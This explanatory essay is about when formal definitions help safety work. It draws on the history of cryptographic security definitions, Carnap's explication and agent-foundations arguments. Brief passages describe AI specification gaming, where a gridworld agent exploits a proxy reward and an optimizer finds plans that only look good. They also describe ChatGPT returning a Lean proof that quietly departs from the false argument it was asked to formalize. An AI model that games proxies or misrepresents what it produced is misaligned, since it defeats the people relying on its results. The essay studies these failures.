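# When formalizing an informal safety problem helps and when it misleads

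## What it means to formalize a safety problem

Formalizing a problem means replacing an informal concept or goal with a mathematical definition precise enough to prove things about. Cryptographers have done this with secrecy, computer scientists with fairness and privacy, and AI safety researchers with harm, side effects and the requirement that people be able to switch an agent off. Each definition became the basis for a body of research. Some of these definitions led to tools that now protect most internet traffic, while others led researchers to spend years on a problem that turned out to differ from the one people were worried about.

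Formalizing a safety problem starts with turning an informal concern into a definition. The next steps are to prove a theorem using that definition and to build a system whose users rely on the theorem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems this way, with three components: a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable), a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings) and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For example, formally requiring that an AI system not take actions that injure someone takes definitions of harm and causation, and the paper concedes that neither is easy to define in general. It also takes a model good enough to predict which actions lead to harm, because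 the proof can be no better than the definitions and model it is based on.

### A worked example: random-looking bits

The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway uses a small example to explain how a definition gets made, in both *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004) and *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012). Programs often need more random bits than they have, so programmers want to stretch a short random string into a long one that looks random. Formalizing this goal requires defining "looks random".

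In the early 1980s, Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, treated randomness as a property of the process that produces strings rather than of any single string. If a method always outputs the same string, however jumbled, a trivial program can recognize that string and so distinguish the method from coin flips. An earlier theory from the 1960s, Kolmogorov complexity, defines randomness for single strings and fits the intuition that a jumble of zeros and ones is more random than a row of zeros, but it had little influence on cryptography.

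The definition starts with syntax, that is, with the type of object in question. A pseudorandom generator is any function

G: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}ᴺ, where N > n ≥ 1.

By definition, a pseudorandom generator takes a seed of n bits and returns a longer string of N bits. This definition doesn't require the output to look random. With n = 100 and N = 200, a function that ignores its seed and always returns 200 zeros qualifies. Rogaway recommends, as a general practice, defining what kind of object something is and measuring its quality separately.

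The measure of quality is a game. A distinguisher D is an algorithm with a button to press, and each press returns a string of N bits. In game 1, every press picks a fresh random seed s and returns G(s). In game 0, every press returns N truly random bits. D does not know which game it is in. After as many presses as it likes, it outputs 1 to guess game 1 or 0 to guess game 0. Its advantage against G is

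Adv(D, G) = Pr[D outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in game 0].

An algorithm that guesses blindly has advantage 0, and one that is nearly always right has advantage close to 1.

Suppose the generator always returns 200 zeros, and D presses the button once and outputs 1 exactly when it receives 200 zeros. In game 1, D always outputs 1. In game 0, it does so only if 200 fair coin flips all come up zero, which has probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. The advantage is therefore 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is almost 1, so the generator is worthless. A generator that repeats its 100-bit seed is hardly better, because a distinguisher can compare the two halves of the string and gain an advantage of 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

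A generator with 100-bit seeds can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so a distinguisher that lists every possible output and looks for a match will beat any generator. But this would take around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer can carry out. The definition therefore has to consider only reasonable distinguishers. Cryptographers either define "reasonable" by how running time grows with seed length, or report the advantage for a given amount of computation and leave the judgement to the user.

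The distinguisher is an example of an adversary, meaning anyone or anything that tries to defeat a scheme. The attack model is the part of a security definition that specifies what the adversary can see and do. Here D sees output strings but never the seed. The definition gives a very general result that checking whether strings look jumbled could not establish. If some efficient program behaved noticeably differently on the generator's output than on true random bits, that program could serve as a distinguisher. So a generator that defeats every efficient distinguisher can replace true randomness in any efficient program that never sees the seed, including programs nobody has written yet.

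### Three places where the chain can break

**The definition may miss the concept.** The computer scientist Richard Lipton observes that a definition can be silly, or lack a property that people read into it, even though it cannot be wrong in the way a proof can. *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* (Lipton 2010) gives the example of a specification that requires a sorting program to return the same records it received, in order of the chosen key. If you sort a list of people by last name and then by first name, this specification allows Alice Smith to come before Alice Jones, because it doesn't require records with equal keys to keep their earlier order. One of Lipton's readers replied that anyone who wants that property should ask for it, which is right, but people can only ask for it once they notice they need it.

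Experts also miss gaps in formal specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labeled it "strong", but a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. Automated tests exposed the gap, which was fixed by also requiring every shared element to appear in the result. Lahiri sees the underlying difficulty as that only the user can finally say whether a specification is right, because the intention exists only in the user's mind.

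Checking a proof by computer does not show that it matches the informal argument it was meant to formalize. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they found that it does not follow OpenAI's written proof. One estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives where the closest Lean result needs five, and the two arguments rely on different series. In a simpler test, they gave ChatGPT a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a false proof, which had the roots' multiplicities wrong, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct multiplicities, so the check succeeded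 even though the original argument was false. Formal safety specifications carry the same risk, because a computer can check what follows from the formal text, but people still have to judge whether the text means what they intended.

A premature definition is one that a field adopts before anyone has checked that meeting it would solve the informal problem.

**The mathematical model may miss the real system.** A proof is a deduction about a model, whereas the claim that a deployed system is secure is about the world, and observation can refute it. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) bases its account of verified software on this difference, using examples from hardware. Proofs about software commonly assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Row-hammer attacks change cells without writing to them, so they can compromise a machine while the proof remains valid.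 The Spectre attack of 2018 similarly broke the assumption that a program which checks an array index before using it will leave no trace of out-of-range reads in the processor's cache. Many modern processors run ahead of the check and leave such a trace.

The random generator has this weakness too. Its game picks the seed uniformly at random. If a device takes its seed from the clock at start-up, an attacker can try every plausible time, and the proof about the generator doesn't prevent this. Applying the theorem to the device requires a bridging assumption, which is an unproved claim that connects a theorem about a model to a real system. Here, the assumption is that real seeds are unpredictable. Rogaway admits that all models contain false assumptions of this sort, and finds it remarkable that the models work as often as they do. The usual model in cryptography, for example, leaves out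 the time, power and radiation of real computation.

**An assumption in the proof may be false.** Most proofs in cryptography are reductions, which show that anyone able to break the scheme could also solve a problem assumed to be hard. Many encryption schemes use the AES cipher as a component, and their proofs assume that no attacker with realistic computing power can distinguish AES with a secret random key from a random shuffling of its possible inputs. Rogaway believes this because experience suggests that AES has the property. If someone found a fast way to tell the difference, the reductions would still be true, but they would no longer be evidence that the schemes are secure.

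Assumptions of this kind are at least stated explicitly. Murray and van Oorschot argue that a formal guarantee is valuable because it concentrates the remaining doubt on its assumptions. With seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, security reviewers could set aside 7,500 lines of code and focus on the proof's assumptions. Those assumptions are still hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to teach it. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "hack-proof" or "invulnerable", although the project's own FAQ disclaimed such descriptions.

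People tend to discover a broken assumption or a bad model when somebody successfully attacks the system. A definition that fails to capture the intended concept can go unnoticed for much longer, because the proofs are still valid, the systems still satisfy the definition, and the people who could object may never see the formula.

### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the step from concept to definition explication. In his fullest account, published in 1950, one replaces an inexact concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the word "planet" as an easy case. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. The ruling excluded Pluto, kept the other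 eight planets, and gave astronomers a rule for new discoveries.

Carnap judged an explicatum by four criteria. Similarity means people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Exactness means the rules for its use are precise enough to place it in a system of scientific concepts. Fruitfulness means it supports many general statements, such as empirical laws or theorems. Simplicity matters least, and decides between candidates that do equally well on the other three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, stresses that all four are matters of degree. An explication can therefore be better or worse for a purpose, but never simply correct. Carnap did not require close similarity. For example, everyday speech once counted whales as fish, but zoologists excluded them because the narrower concept supported more laws.

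Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that similarity and fruitfulness are in tension. A new concept that matched the old one perfectly would teach us nothing, so the two must differ somewhat for us to learn anything. The pseudorandom generator supports their argument. "Random-looking" ordinarily describes a string, but the formal definition applies it to a function, judged against a class of algorithms, and doesn't rate single strings. Cryptographers were able to develop a theory by accepting this large departure from the ordinary concept.

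The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept in this way is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many traditional problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that a problem which disappears under a more exact formulation was never a real one. That reply may be adequate for some philosophical puzzles, but it is much less reassuring in safety work, where a person who fears a leaked message or an unfair prison sentence has a real problem however it is formulated. As a partial safeguard against changing the subject, Carnap wanted people to clarify the explicandum informally, with examples of uses they did and did not have in mind, before constructing the explicatum.

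### Terms from decision theory and machine learning

Formal work on AI agents usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A policy gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Researchers usually call a policy optimal if it has the highest expected total reward, often with rewards multiplied by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay.

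A gridworld is a toy Markov decision process in which the states are squares on a board and the actions are moves between them. In a simple example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. One route takes three steps and crosses a flowerbed, and another takes five steps around it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the long one 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The optimal policy crosses the flowerbed because the designer didn't include the flowers in the reward function. The reward is a proxy, which means it tracks what people want in ordinary cases but stops tracking it when an agent optimizes hard for the reward.

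An expected-utility maximizer assigns a number, its utility, to every possible outcome. For each action, it weights the utility of each outcome by the outcome's probability given that action, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest sum. An agent that follows an optimal policy fits this description, with total discounted reward as its utility. The claim that real AI systems also fit it is a bridging assumption, which researchers dispute.

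### Four views on when to formalize

People can accept all of this and still disagree about when to write the definition down. Some think, as Rogaway does for cryptography, that the definition should come before the design, because designers without one cannot tell whether they have succeeded. Others think the informal question of what people want deserves much longer attention first, since a theorem about the wrong formula may solve nothing. Others expect any formula for something like fairness to leave out part of what mattered. Still others would study how real systems behave before choosing a model in which to prove things about them.

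## The case for defining first: how cryptography defined secrecy

Cryptography offers the strongest evidence for writing the definition early. Before 1982, according to Rogaway, cryptographers could gain confidence in a scheme only by watching smart people try to break it and fail. That year Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what an encryption scheme should achieve, built a scheme, and proved that it met the definition if a certain problem in number theory is hard to solve. Thousands of papers have since followed this pattern, and by 2004 such papers made up about half of the work at the field's top conferences.

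### Shannon's perfect secrecy

Claude Shannon had already given a mathematical definition of secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). His eavesdropper has unlimited time and computing power, and knows in advance how likely each message is. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext (the encrypted message) never changes those probabilities. For every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

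Pr[the message is m | the ciphertext is c] = Pr[the message is m].

The one-time pad achieves this. The sender and receiver share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips the message bits wherever the key has a 1. Every ciphertext is then equally likely whatever the message, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from it.

Perfect secrecy requires long keys, because a cipher needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Pommerening gives a short proof in *Theoretical Security*. For every message and every ciphertext, some key must turn one into the other, or an eavesdropper who saw that ciphertext could rule the message out. A single key turns a given message into only one ciphertext, so there must be at least as many keys as ciphertexts. There must also be at least as many ciphertexts as messages, or the receiver could not decrypt them all. To send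 an arbitrary one-gigabyte file with perfect secrecy, you first have to get a one-gigabyte key to the recipient safely, and you need a new key for the next file.

Even this definition has critics. In *Towards Foundations of Cryptography*, Jürgensen and Robbins compared several natural definitions of perfect secrecy, using probability, information theory and the theory of computation, and concluded that none fully captures the intuitive idea. Under some of these definitions, a system with weak keys counts as perfectly secret, while under others nobody can prove perfect secrecy for a system that intuitively has it.

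For most users, the bigger problem was that Shannon's definition doesn't distinguish between a calculation that takes a second and one that takes longer than the age of the universe. They needed protection only from eavesdroppers with realistic computers.

### Mental poker

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. This requires a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret piece of information. RSA, the best-known example, soon followed. Cryptographers then started using trapdoor functions for much more than sending messages, and one of these uses showed that nobody had said much about what encryption should hide.

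Robert Floyd had asked whether two people who don't trust each other can play a fair game of poker over the telephone. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979), in *Mental Poker*, began by proving that they can't. In their proof, Alice and Bob exchange messages to deal themselves one card each from a deck of three, X, Y and Z. If only one card is possible for Alice given the messages, Bob can work out her card. If all three are possible, then whatever Bob holds, Alice might hold it too. So exactly two cards must be possible for Alice, and the same goes for Bob. But two pairs drawn from three cards always overlap, so both players might end up with the same card.

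The proof assumes that players can work through every possibility. The authors got around it with a protocol that relies on players being unable to do so. Alice encrypts all 52 cards, shuffles them and sends them to Bob. He picks five for her, which she decrypts. He then picks five for himself, adds his own layer of encryption and sends them to Alice, who removes her layer and sends them back for him to decrypt. This only works if the players can remove the layers in either order. The authors also required that nobody could work out a key from a message and its encryption, or find two keys that encrypt different messages to the same ciphertext. They thought these last two requirements essentially made the encryption "cryptographically strong".

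Richard Lipton soon found that the encryption leaked information about the cards. A number is a square modulo n if it is the remainder when some square number is divided by n. Modulo 11, for instance, the squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The protocol encrypts a card by raising its number to a secret odd power modulo a large prime, which always turns squares into squares and non-squares into non-squares. With the power 3 and the prime 11, card 4 becomes 9 and card 2 becomes 8. Anyone can quickly test whether a number is a square modulo a prime. *Poker Protocols* (Fortune and Merritt, 1985) explains that Bob therefore learns about one bit of information per card. None of the 1979 requirements ruled out this leak.

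Lipton considered using only squares as card numbers, which would close one leak but not show that there were no others. Coppersmith's *Cheating at Mental Poker* described two more ways to exploit a careless implementation, one of which involves choosing the random-looking bits attached to a card's name. Designers could have kept patching indefinitely, because nobody had defined what would count as finished.

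In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) traced the problem to trapdoor functions themselves. They compared encrypting with one to covering your face with a handkerchief. People who know you would still recognize you, and strangers could still see your height and hair color. Similarly, a function that is hard to reverse on random numbers might be easy to reverse on English sentences, or might reveal every other bit of the message.

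A proof of security did not necessarily mean that messages were safe. Michael Rabin had proposed encrypting a message m as m² mod n, where n is the product of two large secret primes, and had proved that decrypting is as hard as factoring n. His proof turns a decryption program into a factoring program. You pick a random number i, square it, and use the program to find a square root. Each square has four roots, so about half the time you get one other than i and −i, which reveals a factor of n. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the program works on random numbers. If a program only decrypts English sentences, it will almost never return a root of i², because i and the other roots are almost never sentences. If you start from a sentence instead, the program returns the same sentence, which doesn't help you factor n. An eavesdropper might therefore be able to read people's messages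 without being able to factor n.

### Semantic security and indistinguishability

The 1982 paper required that seeing the ciphertext give an adversary no real advantage in guessing any easily computed yes-or-no fact about the message. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) extended this to all information about the message and called the result semantic security.

Let the adversary know the public key e and how likely each message is, and let f be any function of the message, such as its first word or whether it mentions money. Without the ciphertext, the adversary's best strategy is to guess the most likely value of f, which is right with some probability p. A scheme is semantically secure if, for every choice of f and of message probabilities, every feasible adversary A satisfies

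Pr[A(e, Enc(e, m)) = f(m)] ≤ p + ε,

where Enc(e, m) is an encryption of m, and ε shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial as keys get longer. If 70% of messages are "yes" and the rest are "no", an adversary can be right 70% of the time by always guessing "yes". The scheme fails if seeing the ciphertext lets anyone do noticeably better. This is Shannon's requirement restricted to feasible adversaries, and it no longer takes a key as long as the message. The definition compares messages of equal length, so it doesn't require a scheme to hide length.

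The same paper contains a second definition, which cryptographers now call indistinguishability. The adversary looks at the public key and picks two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. It then receives an encryption of one of them. The scheme is secure if, for every feasible A,

| Pr[A(e, Enc(e, m₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(e, Enc(e, m₁)) = 1] | ≤ ε.

This has the same form as the advantage against a random generator. Semantic security is closer to what users want, but indistinguishability is much easier to use in proofs. The blog post *Psst---It's The Definition* (2013) explains that this is because the game removes the function f, the message probabilities and the success rate p, which a proof would otherwise have to handle in full generality.

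Goldwasser and Micali proved that indistinguishability implies semantic security. If an adversary's answers had the same distribution whatever the message was, it could do no better than the best blind guess at f. An adversary that does better must therefore give noticeably different distributions of answers for some pair of messages. Sampling will find such a pair, and the adversary can then tell their encryptions apart. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, proved the two definitions equivalent to each other and to a third, by Andrew Yao. They took this as evidence that the field had found the right formalization.

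The three definitions start from different ideas of secrecy, yet exactly the same schemes satisfy all of them, so the line between secure and insecure schemes probably doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of wording. But all three assume an adversary who only listens. Their agreement could not reveal a mistake in that assumption, which cryptographers later had to change.

### Why encryption has to be random

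Suppose someone encrypts the answer to a question, "yes" or "no" padded to the same length, with a deterministic public-key scheme, which always gives the same ciphertext for the same message. The eavesdropper can encrypt both answers with the public key and check which result matches the ciphertext she intercepted. If A outputs 1 when the match is "yes" and 0 when it is "no", the two probabilities in the definition are 1 and 0, so her advantage is 1, the highest possible.

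She never reverses the function, so making it harder to reverse doesn't help. Every deterministic public-key scheme, including basic RSA, fails the definition. To meet it, a scheme must have a great many possible ciphertexts for each message, and the sender must choose one at random. Rogaway lists this among the ideas that practitioners absorbed from the theory without much notice.

An encrypted message can leak information even when the key stays secret. In an example from Albrecht's lecture slides, *Definitions!*, Bob openly asks Alice whether she likes pizza, and she sends an encrypted reply. He then asks whether she wants to commit crimes, and she sends the same ciphertext. Anyone who knows whether Alice likes pizza now knows her answer to the second question. Albrecht also lists definitions of secrecy that sound adequate but aren't. If we only require that the adversary not learn the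 key, a cipher that leaves the message unchanged qualifies. If we only require that the adversary not learn the whole message, a cipher can encrypt the first half and send the second half unencrypted.

### A scheme that meets the definition

Goldwasser and Micali built their scheme from the fact about squares that had broken the poker protocol. It is easy to test whether a number is a square modulo a prime. But when the modulus n is the product of two large primes, nobody knows a fast test for the numbers the scheme uses that works without knowing the primes. Carl Friedrich Gauss discussed this problem in 1801.

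The receiver publishes n and a number y that is a non-square modulo both primes. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random x and sends x² mod n for 0 or yx² mod n for 1. The receiver knows the primes and can use them to check whether the number is a square. In a toy version, n = 7 × 11 = 77 and y = 6. With x = 2, the bit 0 becomes 4 and the bit 1 becomes 24. With x = 3, they become 9 and 54. If the receiver gets 24, it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 3 is not a square modulo 7, so the bit was 1.

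To prove security, suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of two long messages apart. If we change the first message into the second one bit at a time, the adversary's behavior must change noticeably at some step, because it differs between the two ends. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit. To test whether a number z is a square, we can encrypt all the other bits normally, put z in the position of the bit that changes, and give the result to the adversary. If z is a square, the result encrypts the message with a 0 in that position, and otherwise it encrypts the message with a 1. The adversary's answer therefore lets us guess whether z is a square slightly better than chance.

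The adversary needs only a slight edge over guessing for this to work. Multiplying z by a random square gives a new random number that is a square exactly when z is. You can ask the adversary about thousands of these numbers, compare its answers with those it gives on known squares, and become almost certain about z. So anyone who gains any usable information from the scheme can also solve Gauss's problem quickly. Unlike Rabin's argument, this one covers English sentences as well as random numbers.

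The scheme was too inefficient for ordinary use because it turns each bit of the message into a number as large as n. Rogaway thinks such inefficiency, together with results that describe only what happens as keys grow without limit, alienated practitioners for years. Theorists and practitioners went to separate conferences and ignored each other. He and Mihir Bellare wanted theory that engineers would use, so they changed the definitions to give an explicit measure of security for a given amount of computation. The early definitions helped make cryptography a science, but they also influenced which problems researchers found interesting.

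### Stronger adversaries

In a public-key scheme, everyone can encrypt whatever they like, so the 1984 definition already covers chosen-plaintext attacks. When two people share a secret key, an outsider can't encrypt anything alone but can often induce one of them to do so, for example by sending an embassy a document that it will forward home in code. The definition for shared keys therefore had to give the adversary this ability explicitly. In the version Albrecht teaches, the adversary submits as many pairs of equal-length messages as it likes. It receives either the encryption of the left message every time or the encryption of the right message every time, and has to work out which.

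This game can test whole systems as well as ciphers. Suppose an engineer compresses messages before encrypting them. A page of repeated letters shrinks far more than a page of random ones, so two messages of equal length produce ciphertexts of different lengths, and the adversary wins by using the lengths to tell them apart. The combined system therefore fails the definition even if the cipher alone meets it.

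**Chosen-ciphertext attack.** An adversary can also be a user of the system, and may get the receiver to decrypt things. Goldwasser and Micali noted in 1984 that they and Po Tong had found attacks of this kind on Diffie and Hellman's model. Such an attack also breaks Rabin's scheme. If the receiver will decrypt numbers on request, an attacker can send the square of a random number, get back a root, and factor n, as in Rabin's proof. The stronger definition lets the adversary ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one it is trying to understand. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme does not meet this definition, because an adversary can multiply each number in a ciphertext by a random square to get a different ciphertext of the same message, and then ask for its decryption.

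**Non-malleability.** Their scheme also lets an attacker change a message without reading it. Multiplying a number in the ciphertext by y flips the bit it encrypts. In the toy example, 4 encrypts 0, and 4 × 6 = 24 encrypts 1. Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor illustrated this problem in 1991 with companies submitting encrypted bids for a contract. A rival who can turn your bid into a slightly lower one will win without learning what you offered. The three required that nobody be able to turn a ciphertext into another whose message is related to the original. Cryptographers later proved that, against adversaries with full access to decryption, this requirement is equivalent to indistinguishability.

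**Authenticated encryption.** People who share a key usually also want to know that a message came from their partner. An adversary therefore breaks authenticated encryption if it can either distinguish ciphertexts from random strings or produce a valid ciphertext that it hasn't already seen. Preventing forgery also helps with secrecy, because an adversary that can't create a valid ciphertext of its own can only get error messages and texts it already knew when it asks for decryptions. Albrecht shows that a scheme that resists both chosen-plaintext attack and forgery also resists chosen-ciphertext attack.

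### How definitions exposed mistakes

Engineers had wanted authenticated encryption for decades, and cryptographers had all the tools to define it, but no definition appeared until about 2000. Rogaway thinks the main reason is that nobody noticed there was anything to define. Cryptographers had already defined privacy and what makes a good authentication tag, a short string that proves who wrote a message. People assumed that anyone who wanted both could just do both.

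This is false in general, because a tag only has to be hard to forge. A tag that contains a full copy of the message can be unforgeable, but sending it next to the ciphertext reveals the message. Some ways of combining encryption and tags are secure and others aren't, but nobody could prove which were secure without defining what the combination should achieve.

Shortly after the definition appeared, Charanjit Jutla designed a scheme that provides authenticated encryption with little more computation than encryption alone. The US National Security Agency then released its own scheme, dual counter mode. Rogaway read the specification and broke the scheme in less than a day, and a second team (Donescu, Gligor and Wagner) also broke it right away. In *An Obsession with Definitions* (2019), Rogaway writes that his break took minutes and that the agency had described the scheme as the product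 of a year and a half of work. He says he is not a skilled cryptanalyst and that his advantage was understanding the definition.

The story shows that the agency's designers missed something that outsiders found quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the definition made the difference. Rogaway had helped write that definition and had designed a competing scheme, so he had also spent a long time thinking about how such schemes fail. His account of what the designers didn't understand is an inference.

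Another example is garbled circuits, which let someone run a computation on scrambled data and learn only the result. Cryptographers had used them since the 1980s, in more than a thousand papers, but thought of them as a technique and so saw no need to define them. When Rogaway and his colleagues wrote a definition about 25 years later, they found that the usual construction doesn't work against an adversary who decides whom to corrupt as the computation proceeds. Some published claims depended on it working in that case, and they were wrong.

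### Errors in the definitions themselves

While working at IBM, Rogaway kept hearing security architects discuss Kerberos, a system that gives two computers a fresh key for each conversation, but nobody could tell him what problem it solved. He decided they were probably working on a real problem, and he and Bellare set out to define it.

The adversary controls the whole network. It can read, change, delay and replay messages, start new conversations, learn the keys of old ones, and take over some of the participants. At some point it chooses a conversation whose key it hasn't obtained by these means, and receives either the real key or a random one. The protocol is secure if no feasible adversary can tell which it got.

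In the 1995 version, this test had to be the adversary's last move. Charles Rackoff soon gave an example of a protocol that met the definition but was unsafe for certain applications that used the key. Real applications start using a key while the network is still running, so an attacker can learn something from its use and then go back to attacking the protocol. Bellare and Rogaway fixed the definition by letting the adversary continue after the test.

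Another problem in the 1995 paper was how to identify which two conversations belong together. The definition has to do this because an adversary could otherwise ask one participant for the key and then "guess" the other's. An earlier version had compared the messages that each side sent and received. The 1995 version required only that some function matching up the partners exist, and Rogaway regretted this almost immediately because nobody had a good intuition for what it meant. By 2000 the authors had switched to explicit session identifiers, and other researchers were still publishing criticisms of the 1995 version in 2004.

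The basic idea of telling a real key from a random one remained through all of this. Still, an engineer who relied on the 1995 definition could have built an insecure product even though the security proof was correct.

A more recent error spread further before anyone caught it. Many authenticated encryption schemes need a nonce, a number the sender must never use twice, and can fail completely if it repeats. Senders do repeat nonces by accident, as the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi showed. A stronger definition tolerates repeats, but a scheme that meets it must read the whole message before it outputs anything, which makes it unsuitable for a long stream of data. In 2012 three researchers proposed a definition called OAE1 that seemed to offer protection without this delay, and by 2014 a dozen entries in an international design competition claimed to meet it. Rogaway and his colleagues pointed out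 in 2015 that OAE1 doesn't give the privacy people expected. Each block of ciphertext depends only on the message up to that point, so if a nonce repeats, two messages that begin the same way have ciphertexts that begin the same way. An attacker who can get guesses encrypted can use this to confirm a secret message piece by piece.

Cryptographers have also defined goals of doubtful value. Bellare and Rogaway's first paper in this area, from 1993, was mostly about entity authentication, in which Alice ends a conversation knowing that she has just spoken to Bob. It was the more popular problem at the time, but Rogaway came to see it as nearly pointless, because Bob may leave a moment later and Alice gains nothing that protects the rest of their conversation, though he allows that it may be just what a smartcard needs. He thinks the pointlessness of a goal "doesn't seem to bother people nearly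 as much as it should".

### What made secrecy a favorable case

Secrecy has a clear adversary, so cryptographers can say what the eavesdropper sees, what she may do and what counts as success. They can then test a definition by looking for a scheme that meets it but still lets her succeed. Rackoff showed with one example that the session-key definition was wrong, and the cryptographers who had proposed it accepted the example and changed the definition. Attackers have also broken schemes with security proofs, but those breaks too give cryptographers a specific attack that the next definition can cover.

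Users such as diplomats and banks also wanted their messages kept private, and could recognize a leak, before any theorist defined secrecy. Rogaway advises people who want to write definitions to look for practice that theory hasn't reached, because practitioners won't be working on a pointless problem. Otherwise, theorists may pursue a problem because it is well known, as he thinks they did with entity authentication.

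Finally, people could build things that met the definition. Goldwasser and Micali presented a working scheme along with their definition. AES seems to meet the standard definition for ciphers of its kind, even though that definition lets the adversary request the encryption of any blocks it likes, which is more than most real attackers can do. Rogaway defends this strictness because designers can prove simple and useful things from the definition. He thinks definitions are best judged in retrospect, by what people do with them.

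Cryptographers benefited from writing definitions before the next design and before the proofs, but they wrote them after years of watching particular schemes fail. The history therefore doesn't show that definitions should come before everything else. Diffie and Hellman's work, RSA and the poker protocol all came before the definition of semantic security, and Goldwasser and Micali worked out what to require partly from how those schemes leaked. Engineers had also combined encryption with authentication for decades before anyone defined the combination.

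## The case for getting the concept right before writing the formula

Researchers in agent foundations, the part of AI safety that studies what agents, goals and optimization are in mathematical terms, think a formula is worth studying only once it captures the intended concept. John Wentworth gives the main argument in *Why Agent Foundations?*. Suppose developers train an AI to find plans like the ones people have labeled good. In everyday life, a plan that looks good usually is good, but an AI that searches hard enough for plans that look good will find some that look wonderful and are terrible. Wentworth compares this to a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded it for weight. Researchers call this failure of proxies Goodhart's law.

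Wentworth disagrees with the common conclusion that every measure is an imperfect proxy and will eventually fail like this. He thinks some concepts have a "True Name", a mathematical formulation that keeps working however hard anyone optimizes against it. He admits that people sometimes succeed without one, as with the one-time pad, which seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got encryption wrong many times, and he expects that with a powerful AI they would not notice the mistake until too late. Researchers who prefer to start from experiments dispute that prediction.

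### Correlation and mutual information

Wentworth's main example is a device that handles secret signals and gives off radio noise. If its designers ensure only that the noise is uncorrelated with the secrets, an adversary may still recover something with more elaborate statistics. No statistical method can recover anything about the secrets from the noise if the two have zero mutual information.

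A small case shows the difference. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the adversary see Y = X². Correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relationship between two variables. It is zero when the covariance is zero, and here the covariance is

E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − E[X]E[X²] = 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0.

But an adversary who sees Y = 0 knows that X = 0, and one who sees Y = 1 has only two candidates left. Seeing Y raises her overall chance of guessing X correctly from 1/3 to 2/3.

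Mutual information detects this leak. It uses entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which is roughly the average number of bits it takes to send the value of a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The mutual information of X and Y is the number of bits you save, on average, if the receiver already knows Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X) = log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. A receiver who knows Y already knows X a third of the time and needs one more bit otherwise, so H(X|Y) is 2/3 of a bit. The mutual information is therefore about 0.918 bits.

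Wentworth tells an invented story in which engineers at Bell Telephone rely on zero correlation and lose the military's secrets. They could patch the design by also requiring X² to be uncorrelated with Y, which would expose the leak in the example above. They could then add the same requirement for sines, exponentials and so on, but like the designers of the poker protocol, they would not know when to stop. If they required every function of X to be uncorrelated with every function of Y, that would amount to requiring zero mutual information.

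### The uniqueness test

Correlation also has sensible properties, so the engineers needed a way to see in advance that it was the wrong choice. The squared correlation of X and Y is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are equal. But the same is true of the squared correlation of eˣ and eʸ, so these properties give no reason to prefer one formula to the other. In a comparison Wentworth credits to Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, the intuitive arguments for a definition are like a set of equations, and the definition is like a solution. If the equations have many solutions, picking one is arbitrary, and we shouldn't expect it to have the other properties people associate with the concept. Wentworth thinks the argument from bits saved has only one solution, mutual information.

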